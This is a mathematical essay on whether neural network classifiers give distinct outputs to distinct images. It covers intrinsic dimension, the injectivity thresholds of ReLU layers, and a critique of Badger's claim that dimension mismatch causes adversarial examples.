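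These methods can also fail, sometimes by overestimating the dimension. One method that Osada tested was off by 2,171 on a 900-dimensional set in a space of 3,072 dimensions, as if it had counted nearly every direction in the space. Osada's own method had an average error of 12 to 19 on such sets, but the published test on photographs only ranks them by complexity and gives no average dimension for CIFAR-10 that could replace the figure in the table.

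Estimates of dimension inside networks give another reason for caution. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Schulte and Rügamer that dimension, under standard definitions, cannot increase under a Lipschitz map, which stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Yet neighbour-based estimates rise through the early layers of image networks before they fall. At the peak in four networks, one version of Huang and colleagues' estimator gave 17 to 37 dimensions, while another gave 115 to 248 for the same activations.

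The uncertainty matters more for CIFAR-100 classifiers than for ImageNet classifiers. An ImageNet classifier's 1,000 scores satisfy the embedding theorem's condition for any k below 500, which is more than ten times the highest estimate in the table. A CIFAR-100 classifier's 100 scores are enough only for k below 50. If the CIFAR-100 estimate of 23 were too low by the same factor as the MNIST estimate might be, the true value would exceed 100, and collisions would be unavoidable for CIFAR-100 too.

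The dimension of natural images also depends on the scale of measurement. A camera adds slightly different noise to each pixel, so the set of all possible photographs has some thickness in every direction. Pope and colleagues, who add artificial noise to images, note that noise varying independently in d directions makes the dimension at least d. Strictly speaking, natural images with noise in every pixel value may therefore have all 3,072 dimensions. The resulting collisions could still all be between pictures that differ only in noise. An estimate of 20 or 40 makes sense only at a coarser scale, where it describes the differences a viewer might notice.

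### Why "generic" may not cover a trained classifier

The embedding theorems concern typical smooth maps, but a trained classifier is far from a random choice. Its design may already exclude injectivity. A network that first converts pictures to grey gives the same scores to any two pictures that differ only in colour, whatever its weights are. Such networks are exceptions among smooth maps but are easy to build. Training can also favour exceptions. In neural collapse, the outputs for all training images of a class move towards a single point, which is the kind of coincidence that a generic map avoids.

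If a classifier has enough outputs, a small random linear change will make it injective on natural images with probability one, even if it was fully collapsed before. Injectivity therefore guarantees little about the distances between outputs. If the change moves each score by at most a billionth, two outputs that used to coincide will now differ by at most two billionths in each score. That difference wouldn't help anyone recover the image from scores rounded to six decimal places.

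An injective map can also have a lower Lipschitz constant of zero. Two examples are a + √2·b over all pairs of whole numbers and x³ on any interval around zero, because its curve is flat at zero. On a smooth compact surface, the generic maps in Whitney's theorem have a lower Lipschitz constant above zero, but the theorem gives no minimum value for it. On rougher sets, the constant can be zero.

### Finite sets of images

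There are finitely many possible stored images of CIFAR size (2^24,576), so a much simpler argument than the embedding theorems shows that a single output is enough.

In exact arithmetic, a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values x, with weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, gives every CIFAR-sized image its own score with probability one. Two different images x and x′ get the same score only if w·(x − x′) = 0. This is one linear equation in 3,072 weights, so its solutions form a hyperplane of dimension 3,071, which has zero volume in the space of weights. There are fewer than 2^49,151 pairs of images, and that many hyperplanes together still have zero volume, so random weights land on one of them with probability zero. The map a + √2·b likewise gives every pair of whole numbers its own value, because its weights, 1 and √2, lie on none of the corresponding hyperplanes.

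Nikolaou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for transformers, the networks behind most language models, where the weights enter in a more complicated way. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the model's final internal state at weights θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. The proof requires h to be real-analytic, meaning that near every θ it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients wherever the denominator is not zero. Exponentials, softmax and smooth activation functions such as tanh are analytic, but the widely used ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. An analytic function of one variable that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere, because its power series at a point in that interval has only zero coefficients. Similarly,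 because h is an analytic function of many variables, it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by finding one weight setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different words, they switch off all the transformer's layers, so that the final state is the vector representing the last word, and give the two words different vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head, a component that copies information between positions, to carry the first differing word to the end. This construction requires vectors with at least four components, which every practical model has. The argument covers all pairs of prompts because, as with the sheets for pairs of images, finitely many sets without volume have no volume together.

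Training could in principle undo this by moving the weights onto the exceptional set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. If there is one weight and L = θ²/2, the new weight is (1 − η)θ. With η = 1, every starting weight goes to zero in a single step, so a region with positive length collapses to a point. With any η between 0 and 1, the region shrinks but still has positive length. For a full network, the determinant of I − η∇²L(θ) takes the place of 1 − η, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this determinant is not zero when all the weights are zero. Because it is also analytic, it can vanish only on a set without volume. Elsewhere the step is locally reversible, so it cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume. Repeating the argument extends the result to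 any finite number of steps, including steps computed from small batches of data.

A network can be injective after any finite number of training steps without being injective in the limit. Suppose a one-weight network computes θx, starts at θ = 1, and is trained with η = 0.5, and each step halves θ. The outputs for x = 0 and x = 1 start 1 apart and are about a millionth apart after 20 steps. They converge to the same value but never coincide. A classifier can approach neural collapse in this way and remain injective at every step.

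### Adapting the proof to images

The proof carries over to image classifiers with fully connected layers and smooth activation functions. One unit per layer, with all the others set to zero, is enough to separate two images. The first unit computes a weighted sum that differs between the two images, and tanh and positive weights keep the values different through to the output. Because there are finitely many 8-bit images, one output then almost surely separates all of them. At any given weight setting, the determinant is zero only if η is the reciprocal of one of the finitely many eigenvalues of ∇²L, so the proof still works for typical step sizes.

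Von Strauss states that either some pair of inputs produces the same output at every weight setting, or almost every setting is injective on the whole finite set of inputs. The argument fails in the first case, which includes any classifier that crops the edges off its input, since two pictures that differ only at the edges always produce the same output. Von Strauss also excludes some common training practices, such as clipping large gradients or weights and storing updates at low precision. These can map a region of weights to a set of zero volume, so the guarantee may no longer hold.

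The conclusion still holds after softmax if there are at least two classes. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from a language model's internal states to its next-word probabilities, by choosing final weights that give two prompts different top-scoring words. The argument is simpler for a two-class classifier, because the probability of the first class always increases with the difference between the two scores. In exact arithmetic, the probabilities therefore distinguish all the stored images, even though the two labels cannot distinguish them all.

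*QuoVLA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the language-model theorem to robot controllers that take in camera pictures and written instructions. The paper assumes that the system first converts each input into a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and that different inputs in a given finite set produce different sequences. The theorem then covers the rest of the network up to its internal state. The last stage turns that state into movements, and the paper argues, as in the weighted-sum example, that any two different states give the same output only on a thin set of weights. This stage needs no minimum number of outputs either.

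But the assumption about tokens leaves open the hardest part of the image question. A converter that described each picture with 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 could produce 2^3,328 sequences, far fewer than the number of CIFAR-sized images, so some images would have to share a sequence. The converter might still separate all the pictures in a particular dataset, but that would need its own proof or measurement. Wang and colleagues regard injectivity as a drawback, since a robot should often respond the same way to different pictures. They add a rounding step to merge inputs that call for the same action.

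### What finite precision changes

The guarantee for all stored images fails when computers round the scores, because ten 32-bit scores have far fewer possible combinations than there are CIFAR-sized images. On average, at least 2^24,256 images share each combination. A classifier would need at least 768 scores of 32 bits to give every CIFAR-sized image its own combination, and at least 37,632 for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

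Language models face the same limit with long texts. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, or about 17 bits per token. There are therefore more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts prompts many times longer. Some of these prompts must share a final state, although nearly all of them would be meaningless strings.

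This does not contradict the theorem, which allows the outputs for different images to be arbitrarily close together. The number of scores, m, limits how far apart those outputs can be. If each score lies between 0 and 1, and we divide the space of scores into fewer equal cells than there are images, two images must share a cell. Among N images, some pair must therefore differ by no more than about N^(−1/m) in every score. The closest pair of random points in the earlier comparison typically had a smaller gap, N^(−2/m), because the points were not spread out as evenly as possible.

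| Number of scores | Upper limit on the smallest gap, all CIFAR-sized images | Upper limit on the smallest gap, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−7,398 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 10^−740 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10^−74 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000004 | about 1 |
| 3,072 | 0.004 | about 1 |

With 3,072 scores, the closest outputs for all possible images can be at most one brightness step apart, which a network could achieve by copying its input. With ten scores, the closest outputs would agree in more than 700 decimal places. For a dataset of only 60,000 images, ten scores leave room for gaps of up to a third of the range. The number of outputs limits how many images a classifier can keep apart and by how much, but it does not determine whether the exact outputs for a finite set of images are distinct.

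## How activation functions and layer width merge inputs

The proof that random weights give all stored images different outputs assumes smooth activation functions. Many image classifiers instead use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Later layers cannot recover the negative numbers that ReLU replaced. Whether a ReLU layer gives different inputs different outputs depends on how many of its neurons stay above zero.

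### Operations that discard information

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies a number t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. As t falls from 0 to about −0.75, GELU falls from 0 to about −0.17. As t falls further, GELU rises back towards 0, so it takes every value between its minimum and 0 twice. For example, −0.5 and −1.05 both give about −0.154.

Some other activation functions, such as tanh and leaky ReLU, never give two different numbers the same value. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, note that a layer with such a function is injective whenever its weighted sums are. But Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, point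 out that leaky ReLU avoids collisions but has an unstable inverse. With a factor of 0.01, ten leaky ReLU steps can shrink a difference of 1 to 10^−20.

Several other standard operations merge inputs:

- Pooling replaces a block of neighbouring activations with one number, often the largest. The blocks (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0, 0) both become 0.9.
- A convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in a picture. With a stride of 2 it skips every other position in each direction, so a filter produces only 16 × 16 = 256 outputs from a CIFAR picture. It takes 12 filters to produce as many outputs as the picture has colour values, and with fewer the convolution must merge some pictures.
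- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It also turns (10, 20, 30) into almost the same numbers, with a slight difference because software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.
- Softmax discards any constant added to all the scores.

Batch normalisation resembles layer normalisation, but in a trained network it uses averages stored during training, so it applies the same reversible shift and scaling to every image. Puthawala and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation, unlike layer normalisation, preserves injectivity at test time.

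### One pair of images or all pairs

GELU gives some different inputs the same output, but it is analytic, so the earlier argument applies and random weights almost surely keep any given pair of images distinct. Two images would collide only if, in every neuron, GELU gave the same output for both of their weighted sums, as it does for −0.5 and about −1.05.

With ReLU, a collision between two given images has a positive probability. Consider a neuron with no added constant (a bias of zero) and independent weights from a normal distribution. Its output is zero for both images if both weighted sums are negative. If the two images, seen as arrows from the origin, form an angle of θ degrees, this happens with probability 1/2 − θ/360. If either sum is positive, the outputs almost surely differ. A layer of m such neurons therefore merges the two images with probability

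(1/2 − θ/360)^m.

This probability is 1/4 for two images at right angles with one neuron, and about one in a million with ten. With 100 neurons it is below 10^−30 for any pair, so a collision among the 1.8 billion pairs of CIFAR-10 images is practically impossible. A fairly wide random ReLU layer is therefore almost as certain to give every image in a dataset a different output as a layer with a smooth activation function.

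Any continuous map from 3,072 numbers to 100 gives the same output for infinitely many pairs of different inputs, and so does a layer of 100 neurons with 3,072 inputs. A ReLU layer needs far more neurons to be injective on all inputs, because it must separate every pair, including the one that is hardest for its particular weights.

### Counting active neurons

A neuron is active for an input if its weighted sum is positive. Suppose an input of n numbers activates fewer than n neurons, and all the other neurons' sums are negative. Each active neuron's output fixes one weighted sum of the input. Fewer than n such conditions leave at least one direction in which the input can move without changing any active output. If the step is small enough, the negative sums stay negative and those neurons' outputs stay at zero, so the layer gives the same output for all inputs along a short line.

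Puthawala and colleagues proved that a zero-bias layer is injective exactly when, for every input, the neurons with non-negative sums have weights that let those sums determine all n input numbers. To see why this condition is sufficient, suppose inputs a and b have the same output, and consider the point halfway between them. A neuron with a positive sum there must have a positive sum at a or b. Since its outputs for a and b are equal, so are its sums. If a neuron's sum at the halfway point is zero, its sums at a and b are opposites with the same ReLU output, so both are zero. Every neuron with a non-negative sum at the halfway point therefore has the same sum at a and b, and because these sums determine the input, a and b are the same.

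Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, give an example of a layer with two-dimensional inputs and three neurons. The weight vectors are (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The inputs (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87) both give the output (0.87, 0, 0). Only the first neuron is active for either input, and its output depends only on the second coordinate, which is the same in both.

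When the input is a single number, a neuron with a positive weight is active for positive inputs and one with a negative weight is active for negative inputs, so the layer is injective if it has at least one of each. The chance that m random weights all have the same sign is 2 × 2^(−m), so the layer is injective with probability 1 − 2^(1−m). This is 50% for two neurons and 99.8% for ten.

An injective zero-bias ReLU layer with n-dimensional inputs needs at least 2n neurons. Reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of every weighted sum, so a neuron that is active for x is inactive for −x. Each of the two inputs needs its own n active neurons. The layer (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) achieves this minimum. It turns 3 into (3, 0) and −2 into (0, 2), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers the input. The inverse is stable, since the distance between two inputs is never more than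 √2 times the distance between their outputs.

Puthawala and colleagues show that in every injective layer with exactly 2n neurons, each neuron's weights point in the opposite direction to another's. When n is 2 or more, independent random weights have no chance of forming such pairs, so a random layer needs more than 2n neurons to be injective.

### How wide a random layer must be

Any given input activates half the neurons of a random layer on average, so 2n neurons provide about n active ones. But someone who knows the weights can look for an input that activates far fewer. Puthawala and colleagues did this for a layer with 2.1n neurons, a width that earlier work had recommended for recovering a given input. They scaled each weight vector to length 1, averaged the vectors, and reversed the sign of the average, which gave an input pointing away from most of the weights. This input activated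 fewer than n neurons with high probability. When they blended it with pictures of handwritten digits, some of the blends were also impossible to recover.

They also proved that as n grows, the probability that the layer is injective tends to zero if the ratio m/n is below about 3.4, and to one if it is above 10.5. Paleka and Clum later lowered the upper figure to 9.09. Two subsequent predictions for the exact threshold within this range differed.

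Clum, Paleka, Bandeira and Mixon studied the set of bad directions, where an input activates fewer than n neurons. The layer is injective when this set is empty. The probability that it is empty is hard to calculate, so they used the set's average Euler characteristic instead. For a flat shape, the Euler characteristic is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. It is 0 for an empty set and 1 for a single piece without holes, and its average can be calculated with formulas from geometry. This approach gave a threshold of about 8.34.

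Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, treated the number of active neurons as an energy and looked for the direction with the lowest energy, as physicists do for disordered magnets called spin glasses. Using a method from statistical physics that had not been proven valid for this problem, they predicted a threshold of about 6.698. They also proved that layers with a ratio above about 7.65 are injective with probability tending to one, which ruled out 8.34 as the threshold.

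Between 7.65 and 8.34, the set of bad directions is almost always empty, even though the calculation behind the other prediction gives it an exponentially large average Euler characteristic. If that calculation is right, the large average must come from very rare layers with extremely complicated sets of bad directions, so it is a poor guide to a typical layer.

Xie (2026) proved the physicists' formula in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*. As n grows, the smallest number of neurons that any input activates, divided by n, approaches a value that depends only on m/n. The threshold is the value of m/n at which this limit reaches 1. The probability that the layer is injective tends to zero below the threshold and to one above it.

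Calculating the threshold requires finding the best description of how the active neurons in different directions are correlated. A description can have any number of levels, and each description gives an upper bound on the threshold. Xie's best bounds were 7.648 with no extra levels, 6.716 with one, 6.7004 with two and 6.6981 with sixteen. These numerical values agree with the prediction of 6.698. Xie also used exact arithmetic to prove that the threshold is below 7.

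A short proof shows that the threshold is at least 4. A classical result by Thomas Cover implies that when n is large, some input almost certainly deactivates any chosen group of slightly fewer than 2n random neurons. The other neurons have independent weights, so about half of them are active for this input. In a layer of 4n neurons, about 2n are outside the group, and about n of those are active. A narrower layer has fewer than n active neurons, so it is not injective.

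For an input the size of a CIFAR image, a ratio of 6.698 means about 20,600 neurons, compared with 6,144 for the paired layer. A typical input activates about 10,300 of the 20,600 neurons, while the least favourable input activates about 3,072.

### Several layers

The second layer of a deep network receives only outputs of the first. These form an n-dimensional surface in a much larger space, so the second layer does not have to separate points that lie off that surface. If every layer did have to be injective on all inputs, each would have to be 6.7 times as wide as the one before, and the third would be about 300 times as wide as the input.

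*Deep ReLU networks* (Stojnic, 2024) calculates upper bounds on the widths that random networks need to satisfy each of two conditions. The weaker condition is that no other input has the same output as one given input, and the stronger is that no two inputs have the same output.

| Number of layers | Width of last layer ÷ input width, for one given input | Last layer ÷ previous layer, for one given input | Width of last layer ÷ input width, for all pairs |
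|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 8.27 | 1.23 | 12.35 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 1.15 | 17.13 |
| 4 | 10.12 | 1.07 | – |

Under the weaker condition, the fourth layer needs to be at most 7% wider than the third, but it is still ten times as wide as the input, or about 31,000 neurons for a CIFAR image. Under the stronger condition, the widths grow faster, and the third layer is 39% wider than the second.

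A network can also narrow after a layer without causing collisions. Puthawala and colleagues show that a random linear map after an injective ReLU layer can reduce the width to 2n + 1, and the combination is still almost surely injective. The dimension count is the same as in the embedding theorem, because the layer's outputs form an n-dimensional surface. A network can repeat this widening and narrowing, so a deep network that is injective on all inputs needs only about twice as many outputs as inputs.

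### Biases and bounded inputs

The thresholds for random layers assume zero biases and inputs of any size and sign. Haider and colleagues prove that biases cannot reduce the minimum of 2n neurons if the layer must separate all such inputs. For very large inputs, the weighted sums are so large that the biases make no difference.

Pixel values are bounded, however, and biases can help on a bounded set. In the example with three neurons, adding 0.5 to each sum makes the layer injective on all inputs of length 1 or less. The two inputs that had the same output without biases now give (1.37, 0, 0.5) and (1.37, 0.5, 0). More generally, large enough biases keep all neurons active on a bounded set, so ReLU changes nothing and n neurons are enough.

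If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a ReLU layer can preserve every image even without biases. For CIFAR-sized images, 3,072 neurons that each copy one colour value are enough. The requirement of 2n neurons therefore does not apply to a classifier that only receives valid images. It does apply to zero-bias layers if the pixel values are centred on zero, because the active neurons then depend only on the input's direction, and even very small inputs can point in every direction.

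### Trained weights and convolutions

Training can leave fewer neurons active than random weights would. Behrmann and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and gave its first layer 3,500 neurons so that roughly 784 would likely be active for an image. That is about 22% of the layer, whereas random weights with zero biases would activate half, or 1,750.

When at least 784 first-layer neurons were active for a test image, no other input gave the same first-layer output. When fewer than 723 were active, the inputs that gave the same output formed an unbounded set, if pixel values were allowed to be any real numbers. When 723 to 783 were active, the set was sometimes bounded and sometimes not, but the inputs in the bounded sets differed from the test image only by changes too small to see.

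A narrow layer can merge pictures that look very different. In another network, whose first layer had only 100 neurons, Behrmann and colleagues altered a picture of a 3 to look like a 6 or a 4 without changing any of that layer's outputs. Keeping those outputs fixed puts at most 100 conditions on the picture's 784 pixels, which leaves at least 684 directions in which the picture can change.

Convolutions reuse their weights across the picture, so the threshold for independent random weights does not apply to them. The minimum of 2n outputs still applies when inputs can have any size and sign. For CIFAR pictures, this means at least six filters with a stride of 1, or 24 with a stride of 2. Puthawala and colleagues show that the whole layer is injective if the filters and their shifted copies satisfy the active-neuron condition on a small patch of the picture.

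Pairing each filter with its negative is one way to meet the condition. Puthawala and colleagues used such pairs in an image generator that turned 256 numbers into 64-by-64-pixel pictures, which were comparable in quality to those from an ordinary generator. Injectivity is much easier to achieve in a generator than in a classifier because a generator has far more outputs than inputs.

### Natural images and narrowing networks

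For natural images, the number of active neurons should be compared with the intrinsic dimension k instead of the number of pixels. If a smooth k-dimensional patch of images activates fewer than k neurons, some images in the patch must share an output. If more than k are active, ReLU may still discard changes along many directions in pixel space, but those directions could all lead away from natural images.

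The neighbour-based estimates of k for CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26. If only 22% of the neurons in a 512-neuron layer were active, that would still be about 113 neurons, well above those estimates. ReLU might therefore merge no natural images in such a layer, although the active neurons could still fail to separate some. The last step, from this layer to ten scores, normally has no ReLU, so any collisions there come from the small number of outputs and would occur with any activation function.

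## The argument that mismatched dimensions cause adversarial examples

Badger's argument that mismatched dimensions cause adversarial examples has five steps:

1. A trained classifier gives every image in its dataset a different output, so it is effectively injective.
2. It is also surjective, because every output within a given range comes from some input.
3. A map that is injective and surjective is bijective, so the classifier is approximately bijective.
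4. No bijection between spaces of different dimension is continuous.
5. The classifier is continuous, but in approximating a bijection it also approximates a discontinuity. Its output therefore changes very steeply in places, and adversarial examples are the result.

Badger uses "approximately" loosely. The better a model separates the outputs of different inputs, the more it resembles a bijection, and the more steeply its outputs should change.

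### Distinct outputs without steep changes

If the random weighted sum that separates all stored images has a weight vector of length 1, its score never changes by more than the distance the image moves. Separating a finite set of images therefore does not require a steep function. However, a random weighted sum is useless as a classifier, so steepness may still come from having to get the labels right as well.

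Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, show that labelling images correctly doesn't require vulnerability to adversarial examples either. They measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images of different classes are 0.212 apart, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. For a subset of ImageNet, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy pictures, the figures are 0.180 and 0.005.

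Yang and colleagues then build a classifier from these distances. It computes how far an image is from the nearest example of each class and chooses the class with the smallest distance. If someone changes a CIFAR-10 training image by 0.1, each of the ten distances changes by at most 0.1. The image is then at most 0.1 from its own class and at least 0.112 from every other class, so the label stays correct.

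Some images might share all ten distances, but adding a tiny random weighted sum of the pixel values to each distance would give those images different outputs without noticeably changing the slopes. The resulting continuous map from 3,072 numbers to ten gives every training image a different output and has no adversarial examples within 0.1 of any of them, so distinct outputs do not imply adversarial examples.

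It is not a practical defence, because pixel distances to training images are a poor guide to what a new photograph shows. Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on new images, since CIFAR-10's test images are also at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. But training might not find such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are families of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm achieves less than 51% robust accuracy on average. Learning fails in these tasks because there is too little data, rather than because the classifier has too few outputs.

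### Whether classifiers reach every output

Badger infers that typical networks are surjective because they consist of continuous, unbounded functions. Those properties do not guarantee surjectivity, since x² and ReLU are both continuous and unbounded but never negative.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, call a type of network almost always surjective if, for all weight settings except a set of zero volume, it can produce all outputs except a set of zero volume. They prove that multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers, are not almost always surjective with ReLU or GELU. With ReLU, if all the weights leading to one output are positive, that output is a constant plus nonnegative terms, so it cannot fall below the constant. GELU also has a minimum, which sets a similar lower limit. These weight settings have positive volume, so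 the definition does not allow them to be ignored.

Most of Jiang and Haghtalab's paper concerns networks with as many outputs as inputs, but this proof treats each output separately and also applies to classifiers. Badger's fully connected classifiers therefore have no general guarantee of surjectivity, though any particular one may still reach every output. The proof does not show that failures are common. If a layer of 2,000 neurons feeds an output through weights with random signs, the chance that all the signs agree is one in 2^1999.

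It is hard to check whether a particular network is injective or surjective. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always decide either property in polynomial time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time needed to decide surjectivity can grow like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs, which is in the hundreds or thousands for an image.

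Some modern designs guarantee that every possible output is produced by some input. A block with pre-layer normalisation normalises the input x, applies a continuous function f, and adds x back, which gives x + f(LN(x)). Normalised vectors have bounded length, so f(LN(x)) is bounded. In one dimension, x runs from minus infinity to infinity while f(LN(x)) stays bounded, so their sum must pass through every value.

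In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that every continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point unmoved. Let y be the desired output and M the largest possible length of f(LN(x)). The function that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself, so some x satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Rearranging gives x + f(LN(x)) = y, so this x produces the desired output.

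The guarantee assumes that input values can be arbitrarily large. Valid pixel values are bounded, and a continuous network maps them to bounded scores, so no such network can produce every possible list of scores from valid images. Badger allows for this with the phrase "within a given range", but the technical report doesn't specify the range or test whether a trained classifier covers it.

For classifiers, the argument does not need surjectivity, because the Borsuk–Ulam theorem rules out a continuous injective map from all images to scores when there are fewer scores than image dimensions. But the theorem only rules out injectivity on a set with more dimensions than there are scores, and a finite dataset has dimension zero.

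### Combining properties of different sets

On the dataset, the classifier is injective but far from surjective, because 60,000 images produce at most 60,000 outputs. It may be surjective on the whole input space, but it is far from injective there. Injectivity on the dataset and surjectivity on the input space therefore do not make it a bijection on either set.

The toy map a + √2·b is also injective on whole-number pairs and surjective on the plane, yet it is not steep anywhere. The map is a bijection onto the line when restricted to certain sets, such as the horizontal axis, where b = 0. But the axis has one dimension, like the output, so a bijection between them can be continuous.

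The same point applies to autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Many have a bottleneck, a narrow layer through which all the information must pass. *Why should autoencoders work?* (2023) describes such a network as a continuous encoder from n numbers to k, followed by a continuous decoder from k back to n. If the decoder reproduces every point of a dataset exactly, the encoder must be injective on that dataset, and the decoder is its continuous inverse. Whether this is possible depends on the shape of the dataset. If a set of images forms a full circle, a bottleneck of one number is too narrow to reproduce it exactly, but two numbers are enough, however many pixels the images have.

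In *Inherent limitations in neural nets*, a web version of the argument, Badger grants that the map x₁ + x₂ is continuous because it is not one-to-one. Badger then argues that training is different because each image has its own loss value, so the network acts as a one-to-one map to a single number. But x₁ + x₂ is continuous and also gives different values to the points in almost any finite collection.

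To extend the property from the dataset to its surroundings, the 2023 report proposes that the network treats points close enough to a training image as it treats that image. If so, the output should be nearly constant around each training image, which would make the map less injective there and adversarial examples harder to find.

Badger also writes that a model with enough capacity, trained on an infinite dataset, would have no adversarial examples, since it could learn the right label for every possible input. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better separation means steeper changes, because a model that gave every possible input its own output would be the closest to a bijection.

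### What the theorem on bijections implies

The theorem is true. Badger's proof for a map from the plane to the line, adapted from a textbook by John Pierce, begins with a curve joining two points a and b. A continuous map must send this curve onto a stretch of the line that includes every number between the outputs of a and b. A second curve crosses the first at a point that lands inside this stretch, so by continuity nearby points on the second curve must land there too. But points on the first curve already map to every number in the stretch, so the map cannot be one-to-one.

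The contradiction shows that a bijection must be discontinuous somewhere on the two curves. Since the curves can be as short as we like, every disc in the plane, however small, contains a discontinuity. Any point could be the crossing point, and Badger wrongly concludes from this that the map is discontinuous everywhere. The discontinuity need not be at the crossing point.

A bijection that is continuous at the origin is easy to construct. We first divide the plane, apart from the origin, into rings, each half the size of the one outside it. One ring contains the points whose distance from the origin is more than 1/2 and at most 1, the next ring inwards contains those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on in both directions. We then divide the line in the same way into pairs of intervals. The pair matching the ring between 1/2 and 1 contains the numbers from 1/2 to 1 and from −1 to −1/2.

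A ring and a pair of intervals have the same cardinality, so there is a one-to-one matching between their points, which can be as disorderly as we like. We match each ring with its pair of intervals and send the origin to zero. This gives a one-to-one matching between the whole plane and the number line. A point at distance d from the origin has an output of size less than 2d, so the outputs shrink to zero as the points approach the origin, and the map is continuous there.

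For adversarial examples, the size of the jumps matters more than their location, and the theorem sets no minimum size. Suppose we cut the plane into vertical strips of width 0.001 and the line into intervals of the same width, then match the points of each strip one-to-one with the numbers in the interval directly below it. The result is a bijection from the plane to the line whose output is always within 0.001 of the point's horizontal coordinate. The horizontal coordinate itself never changes by more than the distance the point moves, and it is the same for every point on a vertical line. A continuous map can therefore be as close as we like to a discontinuous bijection without being steep anywhere or nearly injective, so the last step of Badger's argument fails even if all the others hold.

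### The expansion-ratio experiments

Badger tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method as a quick way to generate adversarial examples. It changes an image x to

x_a = x + η · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss and ∇ₓL, its gradient, lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The method moves every pixel by the same amount η, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With η = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. With η = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network got 87% of the altered images wrong.

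Badger used the method to compare an adversarial step with a random one. Let x′ be the image after adding random noise scaled by η. The expansion of each step is the distance that the output moves divided by the distance that the input moves, and the expansion ratio r divides one expansion by the other:

e_a = ‖O(x) − O(x_a)‖₁ / ‖x − x_a‖₁,  e_n = ‖O(x) − O(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₁,  r = e_a / e_n.

Badger averaged r over hundreds of inputs for values of η between about 0.1 and 0.00001, and interpreted an increase in r as η shrank as a sign of approximate discontinuity. The models included generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones. They also included a diffusion autoencoder, which learns to remove noise from pictures.

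| Model | Layer widths | r as the step shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without a bottleneck | No narrow layer | Little growth |
| Autoencoder with 8-fold bottleneck | 2,000 to 250 and back | Grows |
| Autoencoder with 16-fold bottleneck | 2,000 to 125 and back | Grows more |
| Untrained classifier | Narrows to the class scores | Grows less than after training |
| Trained classifier | Narrows to the class scores | Grows |
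| Trained GAN discriminator | Narrows to one number | Large growth |
| Trained GAN generator | Widens from 100 numbers to a picture | Large growth |
| Untrained GAN generator | Same as the trained generator | Little growth |
| Trained diffusion autoencoder | Same size at input and output | Little growth |

The comparison of bottlenecks is the strongest evidence in Badger's report. All three autoencoders had the same task, and r rose in the order the argument predicts. The autoencoder without a bottleneck could also remove noise from pictures, so it had not simply learned to copy its input.

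The comparison confounds width with depth, because the 16-fold autoencoder has eleven hidden layers and the 8-fold one has seven. The labels "8-fold" and "16-fold" are also ratios of the widest hidden layer to the narrowest. Relative to the 784-pixel picture, the reductions are only about 3-fold and 6-fold.

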